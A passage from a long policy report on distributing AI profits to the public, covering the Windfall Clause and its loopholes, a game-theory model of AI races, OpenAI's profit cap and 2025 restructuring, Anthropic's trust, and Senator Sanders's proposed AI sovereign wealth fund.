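A firm that had signed the clause might also sell its AI to a company that had not. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion in future profits and the clause would take two-thirds of that, so shareholders can expect $1 trillion if the firm keeps the AI. An outside buyer might offer the full $3 trillion, but the sale price would count as profit, so the clause would take two-thirds of that too. Shareholders would again get $1 trillion, and any lower price would leave them worse off.

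The brackets may allow a fourth route. A firm that earned 1.8% of gross world product could split into two independent companies with the same shareholders, each earning 0.9%. Even if both remained bound by the clause, their combined bill would fall by about nine-tenths. A rule about subsidiaries would not stop this, because neither company would control the other. The clause would have to apply to their combined profits for as long as they shared owners.

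O'Keefe and colleagues admit there are probably loopholes they haven't thought of. They also worry that a firm with a windfall would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, able to bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest writing the contract under the law of a place with strong courts, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court. These measures wouldn't help much if the courts stopped working.

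### Three ways to hand out the money

The report's second appendix sketches three possible distributors. A signatory could use one of them or a mixture.

Experts in fields such as public health and economics would manage the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund and make grants to the projects they expect to improve people's lives most per dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues generally prefer this aim to equal payments. The main danger is that a government or company might capture the fund, so its managers would come from different countries, could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own countries, and could veto one another's suspicious grants. The fund's charter would also give an outside party the right to sue managers who strayed from its purpose. Usually only a state's attorney general can sue an American charity's managers for this, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so.

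Every living person, or perhaps every adult, would be an equal beneficiary of the Windfall Trust. The trust could pay money out at once or invest it for people born later. Beneficiaries could sue the trustees. The firm could also pay several trusts in different countries, so that it could stop paying any that became corrupt.

O'Keefe and colleagues mention almost in passing that such a trust might buy the AI company, perhaps after a majority of the trust's beneficiaries agreed. They present this as a benefit to investors, who would get some of their money back. But the purchase, funded with money the company had already promised to give away, would also make all of humanity the company's owner, which is closer to common ownership than anything else in the report.

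The AI for Good Fund would spend the money on using AI to meet the United Nations' development goals, such as ending hunger. Separate teams would work on areas like health, the environment and infrastructure, hiring researchers and buying computing power. An oversight body would fund the teams and close those that did badly. Its board could include governments, development experts, elected representatives and AI firms. This scheme would involve the companies most closely, and some of the windfall might return to them as payment for their services. The report suggests letting the signatory donate those services and deduct their value from what it owes. According to the report, this is economically the same but might be more acceptable to the public.

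### Whether competing firms would join

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used game theory to study the race to build powerful AI, in which each company has to consider what its rivals will do. They found that a windfall clause could make the race safer as well as share its proceeds, although the original proposal was not designed to improve safety.

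"Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause" extends a 2016 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each firm has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest *c − s* wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other firm gets *1 − e*, where *e* is the enmity between firms. When *e* is 0, firms don't mind losing, and when it is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

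Suppose there are two firms, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can overtake only by dropping to just under 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of just under 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. But if the leader were any more careful, the follower would do better by overtaking. The leader therefore stops at 0.4, and there is a 60% chance of disaster.

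Now suppose both firms promise that the winner will donate part of the prize. Bova and colleagues use a "donation enmity" to measure how much less a firm values donations than its own profits. At 0, a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at 1, it is as bad as a disaster. Here it is 0.2 for both firms. Losing is now less bad, because some of the prize goes to causes that the loser also values. The follower has less reason to overtake, and the leader can be more careful. If they pledge about 65% of the prize, the leader can choose full safety, and its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87 even though it gives most of the prize away.

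The pledge has to be large for this to work. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets, a firm that earned 2% of gross world product would pay about a tenth of its profits. With a pledge of that size, the leader in this example would raise its safety only from 0.40 to 0.44.

Whether firms want to join depends on how dangerous the race is. In Bova and colleagues' standard case, two firms sign before they know who is ahead. Without a clause, the model gives a 23% chance of disaster, and both firms gain by pledging the entire prize if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. With five firms, the same formulas give a 45% chance of disaster and raise the limit to about 0.67. At that level, firms would sign even if they disliked the donations more than they disliked a rival winning.

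Firms may also sign later, once everyone knows who is ahead. If donation enmity is 0.5 or less, at least one possible clause would then benefit every firm, unless the leader would choose full safety anyway.

Bova and colleagues conclude from this that firms that had signed early would rarely want to leave. That seems too optimistic. A leader far enough ahead to choose full safety without the clause would pay under it and gain nothing, so only the courts would keep that firm to its promise. On the paper's own assumptions, one firm is that far ahead in 56% of the races in the standard two-firm case.

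The model also assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This protects signatories from being undercut, but it lets any one firm, or a government laboratory in the race, block the agreement. The model further assumes that there is only one winner, that a disaster hurts all the firms equally, and that nobody can make a windfall without risking a disaster. If a company could get extremely rich from safe AI, the clause would cost it money without giving it any protection.

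### What has happened since 2020

No AI company has announced signing a Windfall Clause. Work on the idea has continued mainly through the Windfall Trust, named after the second of the report's three sketches. The trust began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes the original aim as a fund owned by all of humanity, with a share for everyone from birth. The fund would first pay the people in most economic need and eventually provide an income floor for everyone. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

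The new organisation has mostly done policy research. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend system, so the original aim remains. But Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a guide for policymakers who have no plan for a large economic disruption, and promises further tools for governments. The trust has no windfall to distribute, and governments may be a more promising source of one than companies, which have had almost seven years to make voluntary commitments.

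OpenAI is again among the funders. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists the Windfall Trust among 14 projects that will split $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. The trust will use its share to run working groups on economic policy in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, plus one international group. The projects will last six months and report in 2027.

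## Profit caps and companies bound to a mission

In March 2019, ten months before O'Keefe and colleagues published the Windfall Clause, OpenAI, one of their funders, built a similar promise into its own ownership. OpenAI had begun in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, but they didn't want it to become an ordinary company whose profits all went to investors. OpenAI (2019) announced a hybrid it called a "capped-profit" company.

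### How the cap worked

The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came before their financial stake. Only a minority of the board could hold such a stake, and members who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as how much to pay investors.

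OpenAI capped investors' returns at a multiple of their investment, which each investor negotiated in advance, and it capped employees' returns too. The multiple was 100 for the first round, and OpenAI expected to set lower ones later. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that if it succeeded, it would generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff, so most of the money would go to the nonprofit.

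In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million in the first round could receive up to $1 billion, and only returns beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

How large OpenAI had to become before this happened depends on what it was worth when the investor bought in. Take an invented figure of $3 billion. The $10 million then buys a third of one percent of the company, and that stake is worth $1 billion once the company is worth $300 billion. But a company that needs a lot of money keeps issuing new shares, which shrink everyone's percentage. If later rounds halve the investor's percentage, the company has to reach $600 billion. In general, the cap starts to divert money when the company's value reaches

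*V = m × V₀ / d*

where *m* is the multiple, *V₀* is the company's value at the time of the investment, and *d* is the fraction of the original percentage that the investor still has. A lower multiple doesn't necessarily make the cap apply sooner. Someone who joined at $100 billion with a multiple of 5 would reach the limit only at $500 billion, even without dilution.

These are large numbers, but on paper OpenAI's cap was stricter than the Windfall Clause, which takes effect only at much higher profits. If investors value a company at 25 times its annual profit, one worth $600 billion makes $24 billion a year, and the clause takes nothing until profits pass about $110 billion. The clause's top rate is also only 50%, whereas an investor who had reached OpenAI's cap would give up every further dollar.

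### How the cap disappeared

OpenAI said in the announcement that it might change the arrangement "as the world changes", but it described its commitment to the mission itself as legal and personal.

Outsiders soon found the terms hard to follow. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps, and that OpenAI would not disclose the one for Microsoft, which was not part of the first round. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was in the "single digits". In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would raise the 100-fold cap by 20% a year from 2025. After ten years the cap would be about 619-fold, and an investor still below the cap whose stake grew by less than 20% a year would never reach it.

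In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business altogether. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review that October. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. OpenAI's nonprofit is supposed to benefit "all of humanity", so Jennings, who was elected in a state of about a million people, was negotiating on behalf of everyone in the world.

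OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025 and removed the profit cap. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now hold the same ordinary stock, and its value can rise without limit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the rest.

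Those figures imply that the whole company is worth $500 billion, between the $300 billion and $600 billion in the hypothetical example. If the real first-round terms were similar to the example's, OpenAI abolished the cap at about the point where it would have begun to limit investors' returns.

### What the Foundation has now

Besides its shares, the Foundation has a warrant that gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That rise would value the company at over $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. The higher the price goes beyond that, the more shares the Foundation gets. The Foundation's percentage can therefore still rise if OpenAI is enormously successful, as it would have under the cap, but investors keep most of the gain.

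Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the OpenAI Foundation's latest tax filing. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of any other American charity and about $20 for each person alive. It gave away about $41 million that year, or about $1 for every $4,000 it held. This is weak evidence about its intentions, since it had held the new stock for only two months, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported an initial commitment of $25 billion. But the Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American rule that generally makes private foundations spend about 5% of their assets each year, which would be over $8 billion here.

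The Foundation's extensive powers over the company come from a special class of stock, which has the same name, class N, as Anthropic's non-voting shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It can also veto a change of mission, a sale of the company, or most new shares that would carry votes for directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

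The obvious weakness is that mostly the same people sit on both boards. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also joined the company's board at the restructuring, and only one of those seven had to leave the company's board within a year. The Foundation's board is also free to give up its class N stock. It must warn the California attorney general 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. That gives the attorney general time to investigate, at the Foundation's expense, and perhaps to sue, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent.

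Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had asked a federal court to undo the conversion and remove Altman. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reports that a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether the conversion had broken any promise.

In June OpenAI, by then worth $852 billion, filed confidentially for a share offering without setting a date. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's powers, but any new shares would reduce its percentage stake. One observer quoted in Fortune (2026) expects that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure deters buyers.

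### Anthropic's trust and its founders' pledge

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors but does not limit what investors can earn. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that the Trust could elect one of five directors when Anthropic set it up in 2023, and that this number would rise to three over time. The Trust now elects four of seven, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The founders normally choose the other three through a single share.

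The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. Lichtenberg lists four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty in October 2026.

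These trustees are more independent than the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, but less powerful. They have no financial interest in Anthropic and form a separate body from its board. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against releasing it or replace directors, whereas OpenAI's safety committee could block the release. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

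It is harder to establish who could abolish the Trust. A LessWrong user called loops read the company's charter shortly before the listing and, in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), reported finding no way for shareholders to override the Trust. The Trust's special stock could not be converted into ordinary shares without the Trust's consent. But the agreement that governs the Trust was not public, and Fortune had reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. Mowshowitz reads the listing documents as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the Trust if they act together.

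Separately, Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. Lichtenberg estimates that each holds about 240 million class A shares. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026, those shares are worth roughly $21 billion per founder, or $149 billion in total. Giving away 80% would transfer almost $120 billion and leave each founder with more than $4 billion. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has another 847 million shares, worth about $75 billion. If the founders keep their pledge, the combined amount would exceed what the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025.

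But people who pledge money to charity usually decide which charities get it and when. Unless the founders have already promised their shares to particular charities, nobody could sue them for the money the way the Windfall Clause's distributor could sue a company that had signed the clause.

### Three purposes

People credit these structures with limiting private gain, directing money to the public and keeping decisions tied to a mission. A company can do any one of these without the others.

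| Purpose | OpenAI, 2019–2025 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit private gain | Yes on paper, at a very high level | No | Not for investors; the founders have pledged to keep only a fifth of their shares |
| Direct money to the public | Everything above the caps, but little or nothing before then | 26% at the start, through a charity that picks the recipients | About 5% through a fund, plus the founders' gifts |
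| Tie decisions to a mission | Strong formal powers that failed in their main test | Strong formal powers, held mostly by the company's own directors | Independent trustees with weaker powers |

The cap probably never produced much money. The nonprofit had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, when OpenAI was already one of the most valuable private companies in the world.

The main test of the nonprofit's control came in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff.

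Both companies are also public benefit corporations, which gives their directors more freedom to put the mission first. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that the directors' duty to shareholders obliged them to accept it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests as well. But they would not have been obliged to refuse the offer, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests properly. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes expensive.

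### Whether the public lost a right

Critics of the restructuring argue that the public never had a right to OpenAI's excess profits, only a promise that insiders could rewrite. The nonprofit was entitled to the excess, and its board unanimously approved the deal that gave up that entitlement. It is as if a firm that had signed the Windfall Clause also ran the distributor, which then released the firm from most of its debt. The promise failed without anyone defying a court, though such defiance is the danger people usually raise about voluntary promises by very powerful firms.

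Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit gave up far too much. He points out that it had held most of the rights to future profits in a company worth well over $500 billion, and he compares the outcome to talking a mugger down to half your money. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calls the nonprofit's continuing control "illusory", saying there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is arguably such evidence, though his reinstatement supports Weissman's conclusion.

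The critics are right about the cap, but charity law gave the public some protection. It allowed two attorneys general to intervene, and they kept the nonprofit in control after OpenAI had planned to end that control. They had this power only because OpenAI started as a charity. The same law would not give them that power over an ordinary company that had only capped its investors' returns.

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defended the change in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* by saying it would let the company raise the capital its mission required. He added in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). This second argument is stronger than it may look, because the cap made the nonprofit wait until investors had made their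 full return, while a charity that owns a quarter of the company can sell shares and start spending much earlier. Critics of the Windfall Clause object to it for a similar delay.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the capped claims of all investors and employees had totaled $500 billion and that the nonprofit would have received everything above that. Ignoring the warrant and any new shares, the two arrangements compare as follows.

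| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two arrangements are equal at about $676 billion, which OpenAI has already passed. The new one protects the charity if the outcome is modest but costs it most of the money if the outcome is extreme. Bostrom designed his common good principle for extreme outcomes, so by his standard OpenAI gave up most of the more important share.

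Taylor could answer that OpenAI would never have raised enough to reach the bottom row with the cap in place, and that 26% of a large company is better than everything above the limit in a small one. Nobody can check this directly. OpenAI did grow to $500 billion with some form of cap, but its investors may have expected the cap to be removed.

Anthropic's share offering is better evidence about whether investors insist on control. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. Investors will evidently pay a great deal for shares that give them almost no control, so OpenAI's need for capital does little to justify its first plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight. That need may still justify dropping the profit cap, because Anthropic has never asked its investors to accept one.

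## Public shareholding in AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI on behalf of all humanity. Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, wants a public fund to own half of every large AI business in the United States. OpenAI and the Trump administration have discussed a much smaller public stake. Some form of public shareholding therefore appeals to Sanders, President Trump and the head of OpenAI, but they disagree about how large the stake should be, whether it should carry voting rights, and whether companies should be free to refuse.

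### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. BillTrack50 (2026), which tracks legislation, lists one sponsor and no action after the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee that day.

The bill would tax each AI company in newly issued shares, giving the Treasury half of every class of the company's stock. *An End to AI Competition*, a critical analysis from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The bill would override any limit in a company's charter on how many shares it may issue. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%.

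Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but it would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for employees. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first payment, so the fund and the private shareholders own $50 billion each. The company then raises $10 billion from new investors, which makes it worth $110 billion. The fund must still own half, or $55 billion. The new investors will only put in $10 billion for shares worth that much, so the earlier private shareholders' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion, a loss equal to half of what the company raised.

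If the bill had been in force when Anthropic raised about $117 billion in November, the fund would have gained nearly $59 billion at the other shareholders' expense. Companies could avoid this cost by borrowing or by funding themselves from profits. Either would be hardest for young companies with little profit.

The tax covers any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI services. AI services include developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train, so a firm that only distributes another company's large model could qualify. A company that crossed the $200 million threshold would go from owing nothing to owing half its stock, which gives companies a strong reason to stay below it. Splitting up wouldn't avoid the tax, because the bill adds together the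 sales of companies under common control.

Google and other companies with both AI and non-AI businesses would have 90 days to separate them, and the fund would take half of only the AI business. After the separation, no company engaged in another kind of business could "hold" the AI company. The bill doesn't define "hold", but if the word covers minority stakes, Microsoft would have to give up its roughly 27% stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google would have to give up their shares in Anthropic.

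A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. One member would represent labour and another public safety or national security, and others would need experience in AI, privacy or managing large funds. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve five-year terms, could not own stock in the companies, and could not work for them for five years afterwards. The president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

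The commission would vote the fund's shares to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives on company boards could pursue these goals even at shareholders' expense, and shareholders could not sue them for it. American Action Forum objects that representatives with the same goals would sit on the boards of rival companies. American competition law generally forbids one person from serving on rival boards. The bill bans the commission from coordinating competitors, but such coordination would be hard to distinguish from representatives independently voting the same way.

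In his newspaper article, Sanders promised equal representation on each board, but the bill provides only as many directors as the fund's shares can elect. Half of the votes can block a proposal that needs a majority but cannot pass it. At Anthropic, the fund would receive half of every class of stock, so the company would have to issue a second class T share, like the one that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board. The Trust and the commission could then block each other's candidates, and the bill includes no way to break the tie.

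Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care, education and housing. But Congress would have to approve the spending every time, and could spend it all on services.

### Whether the government can tax in shares

The idea of taking the tax in stock came from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they argue that taxes don't have to be in cash, as people usually assume. They cite a 1929 Supreme Court ruling that allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state put back into Chesapeake Bay so that new oysters could grow on them. The court considered the shells ordinary articles of commerce, and they say the same reasoning covers shares.

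The ruling is good support for the claim that a government may collect a tax in kind, but it is less useful for the other legal questions. Maryland took shells that already existed, whereas the Sanders bill would make a company create new voting rights for the government. The US Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, such as a tax on property, among the states by population, which would be unworkable for this tax. The bill avoids the problem by calling its tax an excise on AI activity. A court might ask why a tax on activity depends on how many shares a company has rather than how much AI it sells. Shareholders would probably also argue that the government was taking their property without compensation.

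### Smaller, voluntary stakes

OpenAI proposed its Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. According to the passage Sanders quotes in his bill, the fund would give every citizen, including people with no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the set of ideas that includes the fund as "intentionally early and exploratory".

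Altman had already suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to Quartz. After Sanders announced his plan, Altman told him that he also wanted the public to own equity in AI companies but could not support a 50% stake, according to Fortune (2026). In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company and hoped other AI developers would give a similar share. The stock might go into "Trump accounts", the new tax-favoured investment accounts for children. Axios described the talks as very preliminary, and neither side has announced a deal since.

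The Trump administration already owns stakes in other companies. In August 2025 it acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel by converting government grants into shares at $20.47 each, according to Tom's Hardware. Matt Bruenig of the People's Policy Project, a left-wing American think tank, counts 29 companies in which the administration has acquired shares or debt, with holdings worth about $27 billion in total.

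The government gave Intel grants in exchange for shares, but it has no similar grants to offer OpenAI. Stan (2026) found no legal mechanism for the plan in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suspect that companies would expect lighter regulation in return for shares. They also predict that a negotiated stake would carry no votes, and point out that this government or the next could cancel it. Anthropic was not taking part in the plan in June, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

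Sanders's bill overstates Anthropic's position by naming it as a supporter of a sovereign wealth fund. The bill quotes Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), which surveys nine groups of policy ideas from economists and other outsiders. Anthropic says these ideas are not necessarily its positions, and it lists wealth funds among the policies for a future with dramatic job losses.

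Anthropic set out its own framework in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), with proposals that depend on how high unemployment gets. At about 5%, Anthropic would extend government-backed capital accounts to more people and let the accounts hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds. At 10%, its priority is more generous unemployment insurance. It raises basic income, sovereign wealth funds and "equity-sharing mechanisms" only for unprecedented unemployment, where it says it is less certain about the right answers. Anthropic offers to help pay for its recommendations and has committed $350 million to research and a fellowship programme, but it does not offer any of its stock.

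In the same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would consider a universal basic income, paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. He also mentions universal capital accounts. The essay's section on the economy does not propose that the public own part of AI companies.

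| Proposal | Size of the stake | Votes | Compulsory | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of every AI business above the sales threshold | Yes, through the commission | Yes | People in the United States, through cheques or services |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | No agreed terms; reportedly 5% of OpenAI and perhaps of its rivals | Undecided | No | American citizens |
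| Trump administration's plan | Undecided | Undecided | No | Possibly American households |
| Anthropic's framework | No figure | No details | No details | Holders of capital accounts, and many more people if unemployment becomes extreme |
| Amodei's essay | None | None | The taxes would be | People who need long-term income support, or everyone |

### What a stake would pay

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, says the fund could begin by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The calculation is

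*payment = stake × total value of the companies × payout rate / population*

The office estimates that half of the companies' stock is worth $7 trillion, so all of it is worth $14 trillion. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 each for about 340 million people. If the public instead owned 5% of the same companies, its stock would be worth $700 billion and each person would receive about $103.

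Bruenig estimates that the bill would transfer a little over $1 trillion in stock, about a seventh of the Sanders office's figure. He counts only Anthropic, OpenAI and the business that Google would have to create around its Gemini models. The sales threshold covers far more companies. NVIDIA would qualify because it makes AI chips, as would the big data centre operators and the larger robot makers. The office doesn't list the companies in its estimate, but it could hardly reach $14 trillion without the hardware industry.

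| Companies counted | Their total value | Yearly payment from a 50% stake | Yearly payment from a 5% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI businesses, on the Sanders office's estimate | $14 trillion | $1,029 | $103 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini, on Bruenig's estimate | About $2 trillion | $147 | $15 |

Bruenig's figure now looks slightly low even for his three companies. Half of Anthropic, at its first-day value of $1.3 trillion, and half of OpenAI, at $852 billion, come to almost $1.1 trillion without counting Gemini. If OpenAI alone gave up 5%, the stake would be worth about $43 billion and pay each American roughly $6 a year.

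All these figures depend on the companies being worth as much after the tax as before it. They might be worth less, since investors would know that the fund would take half of the value of any new shares. An article from the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford University, warns that founders and investors might invest less in AI or take their business abroad. The bill tries to prevent such moves by continuing to tax companies that move their headquarters but keep their managers and much of their business in the United States, though it has no similar measure to address companies never being started.

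### Where the cash would come from

A fund that owns $7 trillion in stock does not necessarily have $350 billion to spend. The simplest source is dividends, but companies pay the same dividend on every share of a given class, so they would have to pay out $700 billion in total for the fund to receive $350 billion on its half. That is more than twice NVIDIA's latest quarterly operating income, annualized. Anthropic has just raised $117 billion from investors, and a company that needs so much new money is unlikely to start paying large dividends soon.

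The commission could push for dividends, but with half of the votes it could not guarantee them. Dividends would also leave less money for new data centres, so the commission would be choosing between this year's payouts and the company's growth.

The fund could also sell some of its stock, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz think it could do regularly without losing influence over the companies. That seems doubtful if sales had to cover the whole payment. A fund that started with 50% of each company and sold 5% of its shares each year would own about 30% after ten years (50% × 0.95¹⁰), and it would lose its power to block decisions alone after the first sale. The bill also bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares. The commission might still be able to sell some voluntarily, but Congress could not count on it.

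Bearer-Friend and Polcz also suggest that the government could borrow against the shares. This would work well as long as the shares gained value faster than the debt accrued interest. If the shares fell, the government would still owe the money. Early payments would therefore depend mostly on chipmakers and other mature companies that already earn large profits. This is another reason it matters whether the bill covers companies other than AI model developers.

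The press release says that if the companies lose value, the companies, not the government, will bear the losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the stock, but the fund would still take its half of the loss, and the yearly payment that people might have come to rely on would shrink.

### Oil funds and state enterprises

Sanders's main precedents are the oil funds of Norway and Alaska. Norway's is worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian. Alaska's holds more than $89 billion, according to the Sanders office's summary of the bill, which is also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. That is about $120,000 for each Alaskan. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,600 for each American.

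Alaska's 2025 dividend was $1,000, almost exactly what Sanders says his fund could pay initially. That took less than 1% of Alaska's fund, while Sanders's fund would have to pay out the full 5%. Even with this much larger cushion, Alaska's payments have been unsteady. They fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, rose to $1,702 in 2024 and then fell again.

The two oil funds also bought their shares, while Sanders's fund would acquire its shares without paying. Because the oil would run out, the governments saved part of the money from it and bought stocks and other assets from willing sellers at market prices. Canada's public pension fund, which the Hoover Institution considers a model of independent management, buys assets the same way, using compulsory contributions from workers and employers. Sanders justifies not paying by treating humanity's accumulated knowledge as a public resource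 like oil. Even if that is right, oil does not disappear when a government claims too much of it, whereas future AI depends on people continuing to invest.

Bruenig, who supports public ownership, thinks "sovereign wealth fund" is the wrong name for what Sanders proposes. A wealth fund spreads its money across many companies to earn a return. When a state owns a large part of a few companies for strategic reasons, those companies are state-owned enterprises. Norway has both. The state owns 67% of the energy company Equinor, about 54% of the telecommunications company Telenor and 34% of the bank DNB, and counts none of these holdings as part of its wealth fund.

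Sanders wants the fund both to provide a reliable income and to influence what AI companies do, but these goals conflict. For a reliable income, the fund should spread its investments widely so that a crash in one industry does not ruin it. To influence AI companies, it has to keep large stakes in them. If the commission delayed a dangerous model, it might also reduce the value of its own fund. Bruenig does not see this as a problem, because state enterprises can aim for profit, like Equinor, or accept losses to provide a service, like the US Postal Service, depending on what the government wants from them.

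There is also a financial argument for concentrating on AI. In the survey by Growiec and colleagues, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood describe broad ownership of AI stock as a kind of insurance. If AI replaces most workers, AI companies will probably be extremely valuable, so the fund can pay a lot. If AI falls short of expectations, the fund will pay little, but people will still have their wages. An ordinary index fund offers less of this protection because it also holds the companies that AI puts out of business.

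This insurance works only if the profits go to companies whose shares the fund owns. Competition could make AI very cheap, and other companies might then replace their workers while AI developers earned little.

### What the public would need to own

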